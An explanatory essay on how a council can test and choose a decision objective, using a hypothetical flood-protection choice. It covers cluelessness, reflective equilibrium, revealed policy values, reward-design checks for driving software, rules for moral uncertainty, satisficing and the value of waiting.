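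Lenman thinks that the long-run effects of even ordinary acts are very hard to predict, because small changes in timing affect which people are born. Roadworks for a levee, for example, send thousands of residents home at slightly different times. Some couples then conceive at a different time and have a different child. Those children grow up, affect others and have children of their own, until the world contains different people than it otherwise would have. If this is right, an official told to choose the act with the best consequences has almost no idea which act that is.

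One reply is that effects fade, like ripples on a pond. This is true of many effects, such as those of delivering bricks a day late, but not of effects on who is born, since a family line can continue for thousands of years.

A better reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out when the council compares expected results. Building the levee might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but leaving it unbuilt might too, and the council has no reason to think either more likely. Suppose the unforeseeable effects of the buy-out and the warning system differ by an unknown amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $10 billion. The buy-out leads by $7.4 million on foreseeable effects, so its expected overall lead is still $7.4 million, but it has only about a 50.03 per cent chance of turning out better overall.

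Lenman finds this unconvincing. He compares it to choosing between two plans for the D-Day landings when all anyone knows is that one of them will leave a dog with a broken leg. The dog's injury is a reason to prefer the other plan, but a weak one given what is at stake. The comparison seems to confuse how strong a reason is with how large it is relative to everything else at stake. Saving six people matters just as much however large the unknown effects are. In a related reply, Cowen argued in 2006 that the problem has less force when the foreseeable benefits are large.

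Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the effects cancel in cases like these, where nothing favours one side. She is more worried about cases where there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, paying for bednets against malaria saves children's lives, but it may also change the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good in the long run and that it would be bad. These arguments don't mirror each other, so we can't assume that the effects cancel.

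The river town might face the same difficulty. By keeping the business district open, the levee could support a tax base that pays for schools for a century. It could also tie the town to a site that a changing climate will make untenable. Suppose the council can say only that, compared with the buy-out, these effects have an expected value between a loss of $50 million and a gain of $50 million. On foreseeable effects, the buy-out is worth only $1.6 million more than the levee at a 3 per cent discount rate, so the council cannot say which is better.

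Some philosophers answer that a rational person must settle on a single probability for each outcome, even a rough one, and then decide by expected value. But a small change in an almost arbitrary guess could reverse the decision. Others take the problem as a reason to stop judging acts only by their results. That helps more with choices that depend on promises or rights than with flood protection, because anyone who thinks it matters whether people drown has to estimate how many will.

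Fuel build-up and development behind levees are foreseeable effects. White described the growth of floodplain towns in the 1940s, and foresters were warning about accumulating fuel by the early 1970s. An agency that leaves either effect out of its score today cannot claim that it was unforeseeable.

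## Testing whether the target is correct

An agency that overlooks a foreseeable effect can discover its mistake by watching what happens. A mistake in the target is harder to discover, because people judge what happens by some standard, and that standard is in doubt. Suppose the river town builds the levee and it performs as the engineers predicted. Compared with the warning system, it saved $140 million more in property but seven more people died, so a councillor who counts property calls it a success and one who counts lives calls it a failure. They agree on every fact, so better flood records would not settle the argument.

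Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, claimed that all social planning problems are "wicked" and have no ultimate test of a solution. They contrasted them with the "tame" problems of science and mathematics, such as solving an equation, where the answer can be checked. The consequences of a plan keep spreading indefinitely, and the late ones may outweigh the early ones. The people affected also judge the plan by different values, so they can call it good or bad but not true or false. Rittel and Webber concluded that it makes no sense to talk about optimal solutions to social problems without first imposing severe qualifications.

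Nobody can finally prove a target correct. Scientists can't finally prove a general theory either, since the next observation might contradict it, but they still often reject theories. A town may likewise be able to show that a target is wrong without showing that one is right. To do so, it has to take some judgement as given, such as that nobody should drown to protect a shop from flood damage. Someone who doubts that judgement can also doubt any rejection based on it.

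### What "correct" could mean

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. On this view, a whole town could agree on a target and be mistaken, as slaveholding towns were. No instrument detects moral facts, so realists usually treat careful judgements about particular cases as fallible evidence. A judgement is stronger evidence if people with different interests reach it independently, and weaker if something other than its truth, such as self-interest, explains why people hold it.

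Others think the correct target is the one people would agree to under fair conditions. Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or position. A resident who doesn't know whether she will own a shop or rent a basement on the floodplain cannot favour the levee just because it protects her stock. On this view, the relevant evidence includes anything that shows what she would choose and any signs that a real agreement was unfair, such as a public meeting held while most floodplain tenants were at work.

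The answer can depend on how someone describes the fair conditions. The economist John Harsanyi supposed that each person would assume an equal chance of being anybody and therefore choose the highest average well-being. Rawls gave his choosers no probabilities and argued that they would protect whoever ended up worst off. He meant this for a society's basic institutions, but a council that borrowed the idea would have a reason to favour the buy-out, whereas Harsanyi's version might not give it one.

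A third view is that the correct target is what the people concerned would want if they were well informed and thought about it calmly. Two towns could then have different correct targets. People's choices and opinions count as evidence of the correct target, especially when they have good information. If a tenant refuses a buy-out, then changes her mind after seeing how deep the water would be in her street, her second answer is better evidence. But a well-informed person may still be cruel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, John Dewey held something close to this view, but added that people should also ask whether they could approve of someone who had a given desire.

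A council can start testing a target without choosing between these views. If the target leads to an outcome that nobody could accept, even with full information and under fair conditions, that counts against it on all three. The views differ more about what agreement shows. If everyone affected endorsed the target under those same conditions, their agreement would be nearly conclusive on the second and third views, but only strong evidence to a realist.

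### Pushing the target to extremes

A quick way to find a fault in a target is to imagine that the town has met it as fully as possible, and ask whether anyone would accept the result. The surest way to end flood deaths is to move everyone out of the town, and the surest way to end flood damage is to demolish every building. Both targets are faulty because they leave out the reasons people live there.

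The same test works on rules with numbers in them. The table applies it to three rules the river town might use, assuming every project costs $60 million.

| Rule | Its choice among the three projects | What it does with an extreme project |
|---|---|---|
| Add damage prevented to deaths prevented at $14.2 million each | A (levee) | Picks a wall round one empty $200 million mansion, which saves nobody |
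| Require at least five deaths prevented, then prevent the most damage | C (buy-out) | Rejects a project that prevents 500 deaths and $59 million of damage |
| Multiply damage prevented by deaths prevented | C (buy-out) | Gives zero to a project that prevents 1,000 deaths and no damage |

Few councillors would stand by any of these results. The first rule gives the mansion 200 points and the levee 178.4 because it ignores who owns the property and how badly they would miss it. The second gives no credit for deaths prevented beyond the fifth, except to break a tie on damage. The third gives no credit for saving lives unless the project also saves property. Each failure suggests different repairs but doesn't show which is best. For the mansion, the council could give less weight to rich owners' losses or limit how much any one property can count.

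In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) applied a version of this test to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid cash to poor families on condition that they saw a doctor and sent their children to school. They estimated how much different households benefited and found that choosing households only by the gain in spending on food and other consumption would have put indigenous households first, while choosing them only by the gain in school attendance would have favoured richer households. These households were richer only relative to others in poor villages, but an official who wanted to help the poorest children might not have expected that result.

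A bad result in an extreme case shows that a rule is not right for every case, but the rule may still be good enough for the river town's decision, since the town has no $200 million mansion. Judgements about extreme cases are also less reliable, because nobody has experience of them. Some philosophers would rather accept a strange conclusion than give up an attractive principle. Testing extreme cases also cannot identify the right exchange rate within the ordinary range. Rates of $10 million and $30 million per death prevented both avoid absurdities such as emptying the town, but the levee ranks first at $10 million and the warning system ranks first at $30 million.

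### The exchange rate in past decisions

A town's past decisions provide some evidence about that range. Suppose the council paid $1.8 million for riverside railings expected to prevent 0.1 deaths, and refused to pay $2.6 million for lighting expected to prevent the same number. If it used a fixed rate, it valued preventing a death at between $18 million and $26 million. Choosing the warning system over the levee would then narrow the range to between $20 million and $26 million, while choosing the levee would narrow it to between $18 million and $20 million.

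The buy-out breaks this pattern because no single price per death prevented can explain choosing it. Choosing it over the levee requires a price above $22.5 million, but choosing it over the warning system requires a price below about $16.7 million. The five-death minimum or the multiplication rule would explain the choice, but the council has probably dropped both after seeing the results they give in extreme cases. The council is either being inconsistent or cares about something the score leaves out.

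At $14.2 million per death prevented, the buy-out is worth $33.2 million less than the levee, so the missing consideration must be worth at least that much to the council. The smallest possible gap is $10 million, at a rate of $20 million per death prevented. If the missing consideration is concern for poor households, the council can check by comparing two imaginary projects that prevent the same deaths and the same damage, one in a poor street and one in a rich street. If councillors would pay $33 million more for the project in the poor street, that concern is what the objective left out. If they see no difference between the two projects, they need another explanation for choosing the buy-out.

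The choice may have been a compromise. A councillor who values preventing a death at $10 million ranks the levee first, the buy-out second and the warning system last. A colleague who uses $30 million ranks the warning system first, the buy-out second and the levee last. Each is consistent, and they might settle on the buy-out because it is the second choice of both. A committee's decision can therefore imply a value that none of its members holds or, as here, be one that no single value would justify.

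We can't reliably tell whom officials value from who benefits from a policy. A programme may serve a group first because officials care more about that group or because its members gain more from the help. Björkegren and colleagues separated the two explanations using a trial run when PROGRESA was introduced. Of 506 villages, 320 joined in 1998, and 186 chosen at random waited until 2000. Comparing the two groups showed how much the payments changed household consumption, child sickness and missed school days for different kinds of family.

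They then modelled the value of helping a household as

ΔS = w × (b₁Δv₁ + b₂Δv₂ + b₃Δv₃ + a)

Each Δv is the programme's predicted effect on one of the three outcomes for that household, and each b is the value the policy places on that outcome. The number a is the value of helping a household whatever the effects, and w is the extra weight for a particular kind of household. The researchers looked for the w and b that best explained how the programme ranked 7,767 households.

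PROGRESA ranked indigenous households well above similar families, but they benefited so much more that the ranking implied about 16 per cent less weight for them than for other households. The ranking did imply extra weight for poorer, larger and less educated families, and the 429 Mexican residents the researchers surveyed in 2023 had similar preferences. The weights the ranking implied for the different outcomes also seemed to differ from parents' own.

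These values would explain the ranking, but officials may never have held them. The programme ranked families by a score meant to predict poverty, not by how much they would gain. Officials may also have been wrong about who would benefit, in which case the inferred values would reflect a factual mistake rather than a preference. Separating the weights on people from the weights on outcomes requires at least one characteristic that affects how much a family benefits but not how much weight the policy gives that family. The researchers relied on details such as the mix of boys and girls in a household. A town choosing one flood project has neither a trial nor thousands of ranked cases, so it will learn more by questioning its councillors.

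Even a perfect estimate would show only what a government has valued, which may not be what it should value. If a town protected its rich districts for fifty years, its implied preference is clear, but people there may be ashamed of it. Björkegren and colleagues see their method as a way to prompt that reaction, so that officials can decide whether they accept the implied values and change the policy if they don't.

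### Easy comparisons and driverless cars

A council can test a new scoring rule before using it by checking whether the rule ranks plainly worse outcomes below better ones. People can make some of these comparisons without knowing the true objective function, and a rule that gets them wrong has a fault.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) does this for software that learns to drive by trying to maximise a score, called a reward function. The paper reviews 19 publications and proposes eight checks. The table describes each check with an example from driving and an invented one from the river town.

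| What to look for | In a driving score | In the river town's score |
|---|---|---|
| Points for a method instead of a result | Staying in the middle of the lane | Each metre of levee built |
| Outcomes in the wrong order | A crash above staying parked | An empty mansion above nine lives |
| Too much tolerance of risk | Frequent crashes as the price of making trips | A substantial chance of a fatal levee failure |
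| Loopholes | Driving in circles to collect points for progress | Evacuating the same street repeatedly to raise the total |
| Missing goods | Passengers' comfort | Staying in one's own home |
| Double counting | Penalties for both a collision and the car's repairs | A damaged house's repair bill and its lower sale price |
| Adjusting the score until the results look right | Changing the weights after each test | Raising the exchange rate until a favoured project wins |
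| An incomplete description | No rule for when a trip ends | No stated time period |

A score that fails any of the first four checks is faulty. If it fails only later checks, it may be faulty and needs investigation.

Knox and colleagues' simplest comparison was between a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten publications they studied most closely, and the crash scored higher in seven of them.

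In a subtler check, they calculated how often a car could crash before leaving it parked would score higher. In an invented example, a completed 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points, staying parked earns nothing and crashing halfway loses 100. A car that crashes every other trip, or once every 15 kilometres, then scores the same as a parked one. To move that break-even point to one crash per million kilometres, the penalty would have to be about 10 million points.

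A car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable under the strictest of the nine scores. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but a large error in it would not change the conclusion that the scores are too lenient. One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes matter less.

Engineers have a reason to keep the penalty for crashes low, because a program that loses millions of points for every early crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can start with a low penalty and raise it as the program improves, while keeping the true score separate and fixed. But all eight research teams that described their process had instead adjusted the score by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A score adjusted this way may fail with a different program or on different roads, and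 the adjustments can hide how little it penalises crashes.

The river town can copy the risk check. Suppose an engineer proposes an untested levee design that would score 178.4 if it held. If it failed, it would cause 40 extra deaths and prevent no damage, scoring −568 at $14.2 million per death. The warning system is certain to score 137.8. The new design has the higher expected score as long as its chance of failure is below about 5.4 per cent (roughly 1 in 18). Residents may have no opinion about whether preventing a death is worth $14.2 million, but they can say whether they would accept a 1 in 18 chance of 40 deaths. If they would not, either the $14.2 million rate is too low or the score should penalise deaths in a single disaster more heavily than the same number of separate deaths.

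A score can also be partly right. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a graded measure of how closely a score's ranking of outcomes matches people's rankings. In a simple version, the council could ask residents to compare ten pairs of outcomes, then take the share of pairs on which the score agrees with them and subtract the share on which it disagrees. Eight agreements and two disagreements would give 0.6. The council could use this figure to compare two draft rules, but it gives a trivial disagreement the same weight as a horrifying one.

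Easy comparisons detect gross faults that experts miss, as the driving scores show. But they only cover cases where people already agree, so a score that passes all of them may still be wrong about the levee and the warning system, on which reasonable residents disagree.

### Making judgements and principles fit together

For harder cases, philosophers most often use a method Rawls named "reflective equilibrium". People start with their judgements about particular cases and look for principles that would explain them. When a judgement and a principle conflict, they revise whichever they find less convincing, and they stop when the judgements and principles agree. Rawls wanted people to start from considered judgements, made by people who are calm and well informed and who have nothing to gain from the answer.

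Suppose the river town's council judges that it would be wrong to let seven more people die to protect shops, and absurd to spend $600 million to prevent one expected death. Giving life absolute priority conflicts only with the second judgement. A rate of $14.2 million conflicts only with the first, because the council would then choose the levee. A rate of $25 million fits both, and the council could accept it without further testing.

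That would be a narrow reflective equilibrium, in which the principles do little more than match what people already thought. Rawls and the philosopher Norman Daniels preferred a wide one, reached by also considering rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant knowledge from other fields. A councillor might point out that $25 million is well above what most residents would pay for their own safety, so the town would be spending their money on protection they don't want at that price. The council might then realise that it had been picturing seven people trapped on roofs, when the figure represented small risks to thousands. It could return to $14.2 million and set a maximum risk for any one household, or decide that the first judgement still stands.

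Daniels added the condition that the outside knowledge must have some support of its own, to stop people arguing in a circle. If the council defends a high rate by claiming that residents care about little except safety, and believes this only because it is convinced that lives matter most, the claim adds no support for the rate.

Critics object that if people start with prejudiced judgements, the method only makes those judgements consistent with one another. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued that someone's firm belief in something is no reason to think it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* also describes a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, which found that the order and wording of moral puzzles swayed professional philosophers. Neither expertise nor time to reflect made them less susceptible.

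Defenders reply that this objection applies to the narrow version. In the wide version, evidence of bias is part of the outside knowledge, so a council that learns about such effects can ask the same question in several orders and distrust answers that change. Peter Singer complains that a method that absorbs every criticism in this way is nearly empty. T. M. Scanlon partly agrees, but says the method does rule out treating any kind of judgement as beyond question, or excluding any kind, from the start.

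These replies work better against some biases than others. Psychologists can detect an effect of wording by changing the words, but a bias is harder to notice when everyone in the discussion shares it and benefits from it. Anderson (2015) argues from the history of American slavery that moral arguments, including the Golden Rule, largely failed to overcome biases that came from racism and unequal power. Slaveholders could interpret their principles in ways that justified slavery.

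Rawls's rule about having nothing to gain would sensibly exclude a town councillor who owns a shop behind the levee, but it would also exclude the floodplain tenants, who know most about what a flood or a forced move is like. A better approach is to hear from people with opposing interests and give more weight to judgements they share. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit similarly discussed their theory of disadvantage with disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, then revised it in response.

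Two councils could follow the method carefully and still disagree. Scanlon advises each to find where their reasoning diverged, which might be at a starting judgement, a principle one of them never considered, or a later revision. This often narrows a general disagreement about values to a smaller question they can discuss. If neither finds a mistake, both positions may be equally justified, and the method provides no way to choose between them.

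### Living under the target

Dewey thought that argument could make a value judgement plausible, but that people had to act on the judgement to find out whether it was sound. He held that calling something good predicts that people who try it will value the results, and this prediction can fail. Welchman notes in *Dewey's moral philosophy* (2010) that Dewey thought value judgements could be true or false in this practical sense without assuming special moral facts.

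He also argued that people don't fully know what they want until they know what it takes to get it. For example, someone who is sure she wants to walk to a lake may find a deep ditch in the way, with only a narrow log to cross it. If she has poor balance, she may decide that the lake isn't worth the risk. Similarly, a council that sets out to prevent as many deaths as possible may reconsider that target when it discovers that preventing the next few would require moving a hundred families who want to stay.

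Elizabeth Anderson has developed this idea through what John Stuart Mill called "experiments in living". Her first example, in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), is Mill's own life. His father raised him on the doctrine of Jeremy Bentham, who measured the good by quantities of pleasure. At 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about, and realised that he would not. He fell into a long depression, and poetry helped him recover. Anderson takes this as evidence against Bentham's theory, which did not recognise a difference in quality between higher and lower pleasures. But this is only one case, and Mill's strict upbringing may have been as much to blame as the doctrine.

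Anderson's larger example is the end of slavery. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she treats the free labour systems that replaced it in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments. Whether they were seen as successes depended on who judged them. In Jamaica, many freed people left the plantations to farm their own land, and sugar output fell. Planters who judged freedom by sugar exports called it a failure, but people who now worked for themselves had good reason to disagree. Anderson argues that such experiments are more likely to correct bias when everyone affected helps design them and interpret the results.

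In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), Anderson proposes judging a change in people's views by how it came about instead of whether it matches the answer someone already prefers. There is reason to think the new view is better if it came from learning something or correcting a bias, but not if it came from silencing critics. This partly answers the problem of judging results by a standard that is itself in doubt. Deciding what counts as learning or bias still involves some values, but people who disagree about the levee may well agree that the town should not silence its critics.

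The river town could test a target on smaller decisions, such as drains and road closures, before using it to choose a $60 million project. After two or three years, it could ask residents whether they still accept the reasons for those decisions. Floodplain tenants should help write the questions, because a survey that covers only damage to buildings will miss other losses.

The main objection is that people adapt to what they have. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey from Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine, in which widowers were far more likely than widows to report poor health, although widows were generally more deprived. People who expect little may stop complaining. Dewey himself observed that people become attached to their habits, and that acting on a value changes what they care about. If families from the floodplain say ten years after the buy-out that they are content,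 their lives may be better, or they may have given up hope of going back.

Adaptation can reflect learning as well as resignation. Someone who comes to enjoy a new neighbourhood after making friends there has found out something about it. One way to tell the two apart is to ask people who have lived under both arrangements and could return to the old one. If displaced families could afford to move back to a similar riverside street and choose not to, their contentment is less likely to be resignation. The council can also compare what people report with things that adaptation changes less, such as illness, debt and how far they have to travel to work.

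People tend to get used to things, so continued complaints are stronger evidence against a target than contentment is evidence for it. If families are still angry about the buy-out after ten years, the council should take their anger very seriously.

Flood protection has another problem that better surveys can't fix. Residents could endorse the levee after living behind it for ten years without a flood. When a flood comes, anyone it kills will be missing from the next survey. A council that relied only on resident satisfaction would hear from the shop owners whose stock the levee saved, but not from the seven people who would have lived if the town had bought the warning system.

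## Deciding while unsure of the target

The tests of a target can rule out bad candidates and still leave several good ones. Suppose three survive in the river town.

| View | What it counts | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Money value | Damage prevented, plus $14.2 million per death prevented | A (178.4), C (145.2), B (137.8) |
| Life first | Deaths prevented, with damage only as a tie-breaker | B (9), C (6), A (2) |
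| Double weight | As money value, but with poor households' property counted twice | C (205.2), A (178.4), B (137.8) |

The council knows roughly what each project would do, but not which view is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jansenist theologians in the seventeenth century held that people should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Their Jesuit opponents allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it. The Jansenist rule would forbid all of the town's options, because every project is wrong on two of the three views and doing nothing is wrong on all three.

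*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) compares the main modern rules for deciding when unsure which moral view is correct. These rules start from the decision-maker's credence in each view, which is her confidence, as a percentage, that the view is correct.

### Following the likeliest view

Suppose the council has 40 per cent credence in money value, 35 per cent in life first and 25 per cent in double weight. The simplest rule is to act on the most likely view, which here means building the levee. The council then does not have to compare how much is at stake under different views.

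But the answer depends on how the council counts views. Suppose a member splits money value into two versions, one using $14.2 million per death and the other $13 million, and the council gives each a 20 per cent probability. Life first is now the most likely single view, so the town buys the warning system, even though both versions of money value still favour the levee.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, proposed treating two views as one only if they agree on every possible choice. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the favourite view might then have very little support. In their example, someone has 2 per cent credence in a view that favours one option, and 1 per cent in each of 98 slightly different views that all favour another. Under the rule, she should choose the first option, even though she has 98 per cent credence in views that favour the second.

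Choosing the option that is most likely to be best avoids this problem. The levee is still the choice, with a 40 per cent chance of being best, however many versions of the money-value view there are. But this rule considers only which option each view ranks first. It ignores the fact that all three views rank the buy-out first or second, while the life-first view ranks the levee last.

Both rules also ignore how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a doctor who is evenly split on whether chimpanzee welfare matters. Two of her options are each right on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and a third is slightly wrong on both. They think she should choose the third, even though she is certain it is wrong.

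In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson later found that following the most likely view can also lead to a series of choices that is worse, in expectation, on every view the person takes seriously. Suppose the council considers two views equally likely today, and an inquiry will make one of them seem slightly more likely. The council will then take an action worth 1 point on that view and minus 10 on the other. Each view has an even chance of being the one the inquiry favours, so the average result on either view is a loss of 4.5 points. On both views, the council would do better to ignore the inquiry and take neither action.

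### Maximising expected value across views

Another rule is to multiply an option's score on each view by the credence in that view, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. MacAskill and colleagues favour this rule where scores on different views are comparable. They argue that people should treat doubt about values like doubt about facts. For example, someone who doesn't know the thousandth digit of pi should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7, even though the digit is already fixed.

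The rule works fairly well for the money value and double weight views if the council assumes that both views agree on the value of business property and on the value of preventing a death. With credence split evenly between them, the levee scores 178.4 and the buy-out 175.2. The buy-out scores higher once credence in double weight passes about 55 per cent.

The council could equally assume that the two views agree about poor households' property, and that double weight counts everything else half as much. Double weight still ranks the options in the same order, but its scores become 89.2 for the levee and 102.6 for the buy-out. The council would then need about 71 per cent credence in double weight to choose the buy-out. Neither view shows which scale is right. *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) gives a counterexample to the rule, and suggests that the rule fails because such comparisons between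 moral theories are meaningless.

Life first is even harder to include because it has no exchange rate between lives and money. Suppose the council represents it with a value of $1 billion per prevented death and splits the rest of its credence evenly between the other two views. The warning system is then the better choice if the council's credence in life first is above about 1.3 per cent. A view with extreme stakes can therefore determine the decision even if the council thinks it is very unlikely to be right. The council could ignore views below some minimum credence, but any cut-off would be arbitrary, and the result would again depend on how it counted views.

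### Letting the views vote

A vote needs only a ranking of the options under each view, not a common scale across views. The Borda rule gives each of the three options 2 points for every first place, 1 for every second place and 0 for every last place. The table shows the result if the three views are equally likely.

| View | A (levee) | B (warning system) | C (buy-out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money value | 2 | 0 | 1 |
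| Life first | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Double weight | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The buy-out wins, although it ranks first under only one view. If the views are not equally likely, the council multiplies each view's points by its credence in that view.

| Money value | Life first | Double weight | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 1.05 | 0.70 | 1.25 | Buy-out |
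| 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.40 | 0.40 | 1.20 | Levee |
| 25% | 55% | 20% | 0.70 | 1.10 | 1.20 | Buy-out |
| 15% | 70% | 15% | 0.45 | 1.40 | 1.15 | Warning system |

The levee wins only if credence in money value is above 50 per cent. The warning system wins only if credence in life first is above 50 per cent plus half the credence in double weight.

When life first has 55 per cent credence, the warning system would beat each of the other projects head-to-head, yet the buy-out wins on points. Many voting theorists would object to that, but MacAskill and colleagues accept it because head-to-head methods have a worse fault. In their example, a military commander's credence in one moral view rises from about 6 to 25 per cent, and the head-to-head method then switches to an option that this view ranks below the original choice.

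The points system has its own serious weakness, because adding similar options can change the winner. Suppose the engineers add two more levee designs, each preventing as many deaths as the one before but slightly less damage. With five options, a first place is worth 4 points, and if the three views are equally likely, the original levee beats the buy-out by 9 points to 8. MacAskill and colleagues would divide an option's weight among its copies. This works for identical copies, but here it only produces a tie between the levee and the buy-out. The council would do better to vote on the type of project first and the design afterwards.

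A ranking also leaves out how far apart the options are. To account for this, MacAskill and colleagues use variance voting, which rescales each view's scores to the same spread before weighting them by credence. They argue that this gives every view equal influence. If the council scores life first by deaths prevented, variance voting also picks the buy-out when the views are equally likely. But with credences of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, the levee wins by 0.15 to 0.13, because it scores so far above the buy-out on money value.

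Gustafsson's objection applies to both methods. When there are only two options, each method follows the more likely view, so the council in the inquiry example does just as badly.

The council also has to decide whose credences to use. Nine councillors who are each certain of different views are in a different position from one who is unsure. In *Moral uncertainty and public justification*, Barrett and Schmidt combine work on personal uncertainty with the principle that a state may act only if it can justify the action to all reasonable people. A resident who firmly believes in life first may not accept a decision based on the council's doubts about that view. The council could at least publish its credences and show which other credences would have changed the result.

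### Bargaining between views

Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the decision-maker thinks it is to be true. He called this "a kind of metaphor" that left some details open. Newberry and Ord (2021) filled in some of them in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their preferred version, an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Delegates for an unlikely view therefore keep some influence, and delegates for a likely view have a reason to make a deal rather than risk losing the vote.

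Suppose the river town's three views have equal numbers of delegates. Without a deal, each project has a one in three chance of being chosen. The life-first delegates would prefer the buy-out to this lottery, because it prevents six deaths and the lottery prevents 5.7 on average. The double-weight delegates already rank the buy-out first. But the buy-out scores 145.2 on money value and the lottery averages 153.8, so the money-value delegates would want something worth at least $8.6 million in return, such as better drains for the shops.

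The main difficulty is deciding what happens if the sides can't agree. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) develops the idea with the mathematics of bargaining. A standard rule, due to the mathematician John Nash, multiplies together each side's gain over the no-deal outcome and picks the option with the highest product. If the town builds nothing without a deal, the products are about 179,000 for the buy-out, 171,000 for the warning system and 64,000 for the levee. If the levee goes ahead without a deal, both other projects are worse than the levee on money value, so the levee stays. Real negotiators can walk away from a bargain, but there is no obvious equivalent for theories in one person's mind, and the choice of default may determine the result.

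### Whether moral uncertainty should matter

Some philosophers reject all of these rules. In *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, Elizabeth Harman (2015) considers someone who is 90 per cent sure that an act is morally required and 10 per cent sure that it is deeply wrong. If the act is required, skipping it would be only a minor wrong. Harman argues that if the act is in fact required, the person should do it whatever their doubts, even though caution seems to favour skipping it. Otherwise, she argues, people would have an excuse for terrible acts whenever they sincerely held a false moral view.

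MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone does not excuse anyone. But they think someone who has honestly examined the evidence and arguments, and then avoids the risk of a grave wrong, deserves praise. Harman may still be right that, in one sense, people ought to do whatever is actually right. That does not help a council choose when it has to spend the money without knowing which view is correct.

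Critics also ask what people should do if they are unsure which rule for handling uncertainty is correct, since choosing one could require a further rule, then another, without end. In practice, a council can check whether the rules agree. If the three views are equally likely, the points vote, head-to-head contests and variance voting all choose the buy-out, so the council does not have to decide which is best.

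### Minimum standards and settling for good enough

The council can also guard against a bad choice without weighing the views, for example by requiring a minimum number of deaths prevented, such as the minimum of five that leads to the buy-out. Councillors who disagree about the exchange rate, or about whether to have one, may still agree that preventing two deaths, as the levee does, is not enough.

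A floor makes the decision depend heavily on one estimate. If the engineers lowered their estimate of the deaths the buy-out would prevent from 6 to 4.9, the town would have to switch to the warning system, so supporters of the buy-out would have a strong reason to dispute the revision. If no affordable project met the floor, the town would build nothing, even if one project could prevent four deaths.

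The American economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), doubted that people have the knowledge or computing skill to find the best option. He proposed satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a set standard and then stopping. If the river town requires an option to prevent at least five deaths and $50 million of damage, only the buy-out passes. If the town lowers the first requirement to two deaths prevented, the levee also passes, and the town takes whichever of the two it examines first.

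Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than 60 years of research and found that satisficing usually does worse than optimising when people know the probabilities, but can do very well when they don't. The town may have reliable probabilities for next year's flood, but not for how it will grow or which view is right. The 2026 theorem on limited optimisation also supports restraint, since it shows that a restrained agent can improve on a safe default even with a poor proxy. However, a town that satisfices may stop just before finding a much better project, and standards based on what past projects achieved may keep its ambitions low.

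### Waiting for better information

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. Nobody can undo the development, but a society that waits may learn what the wilderness is worth. Waiting therefore has a value that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. The OECD gives three conditions for this value to exist: uncertainty, a step that is hard to reverse, and a chance to learn more before taking it.

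Suppose the river town's council is evenly split between money value and double weight, with both scaled to give business property the same value. The case for double weight depends partly on how badly floods hurt poor households, and the council believes a study would settle the matter. If it decides now, the best choice is the levee, worth 178.4. If it waits, it has an even chance of choosing the levee, worth 178.4, or the buy-out, worth 205.2, for an average of 191.8. The study is therefore worth up to $13.4 million.

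If each year without a project costs the town $5 million in expected deaths and damage, it is worth waiting two years for the study but not three. A study with an 80 per cent chance of giving the right answer would be worth $7.4 million, which would justify only one year's delay.

Delay may also lead to deaths, which are as irreversible as a levee. If deaths make up half of the yearly $5 million, a two-year wait means about 0.35 expected deaths. People who oppose every project can keep asking for another study, while builders put up more homes on the floodplain. The council can limit the harm from waiting by setting a final date for its decision and renting temporary sirens in the meantime.

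London's plan for tidal flooding postpones decisions but sets deadlines for them. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the first full review kept open every option for replacing the Thames Barrier, but moved the deadline for choosing one from 2050 to 2040. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains that sea levels had risen about as fast as predicted in the original plan, so the barrier's replacement date of 2070 did not need to change. But the barrier was closing more often, which suggested that defences upstream would need raising sooner, so the review moved the deadline for that work from 2065 to 2050.

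### Planning a review of the target

A council that is unsure of its target should record, before it acts, why it chose that target and which findings would change its mind. If it chose the buy-out, the reason might be that floodplain households are poor and suffer more from each dollar of damage. On the earlier figures, the levee becomes the better choice if those households have more than about 64 per cent of the average income, so the council could promise to reopen the decision if a survey shows that they do.

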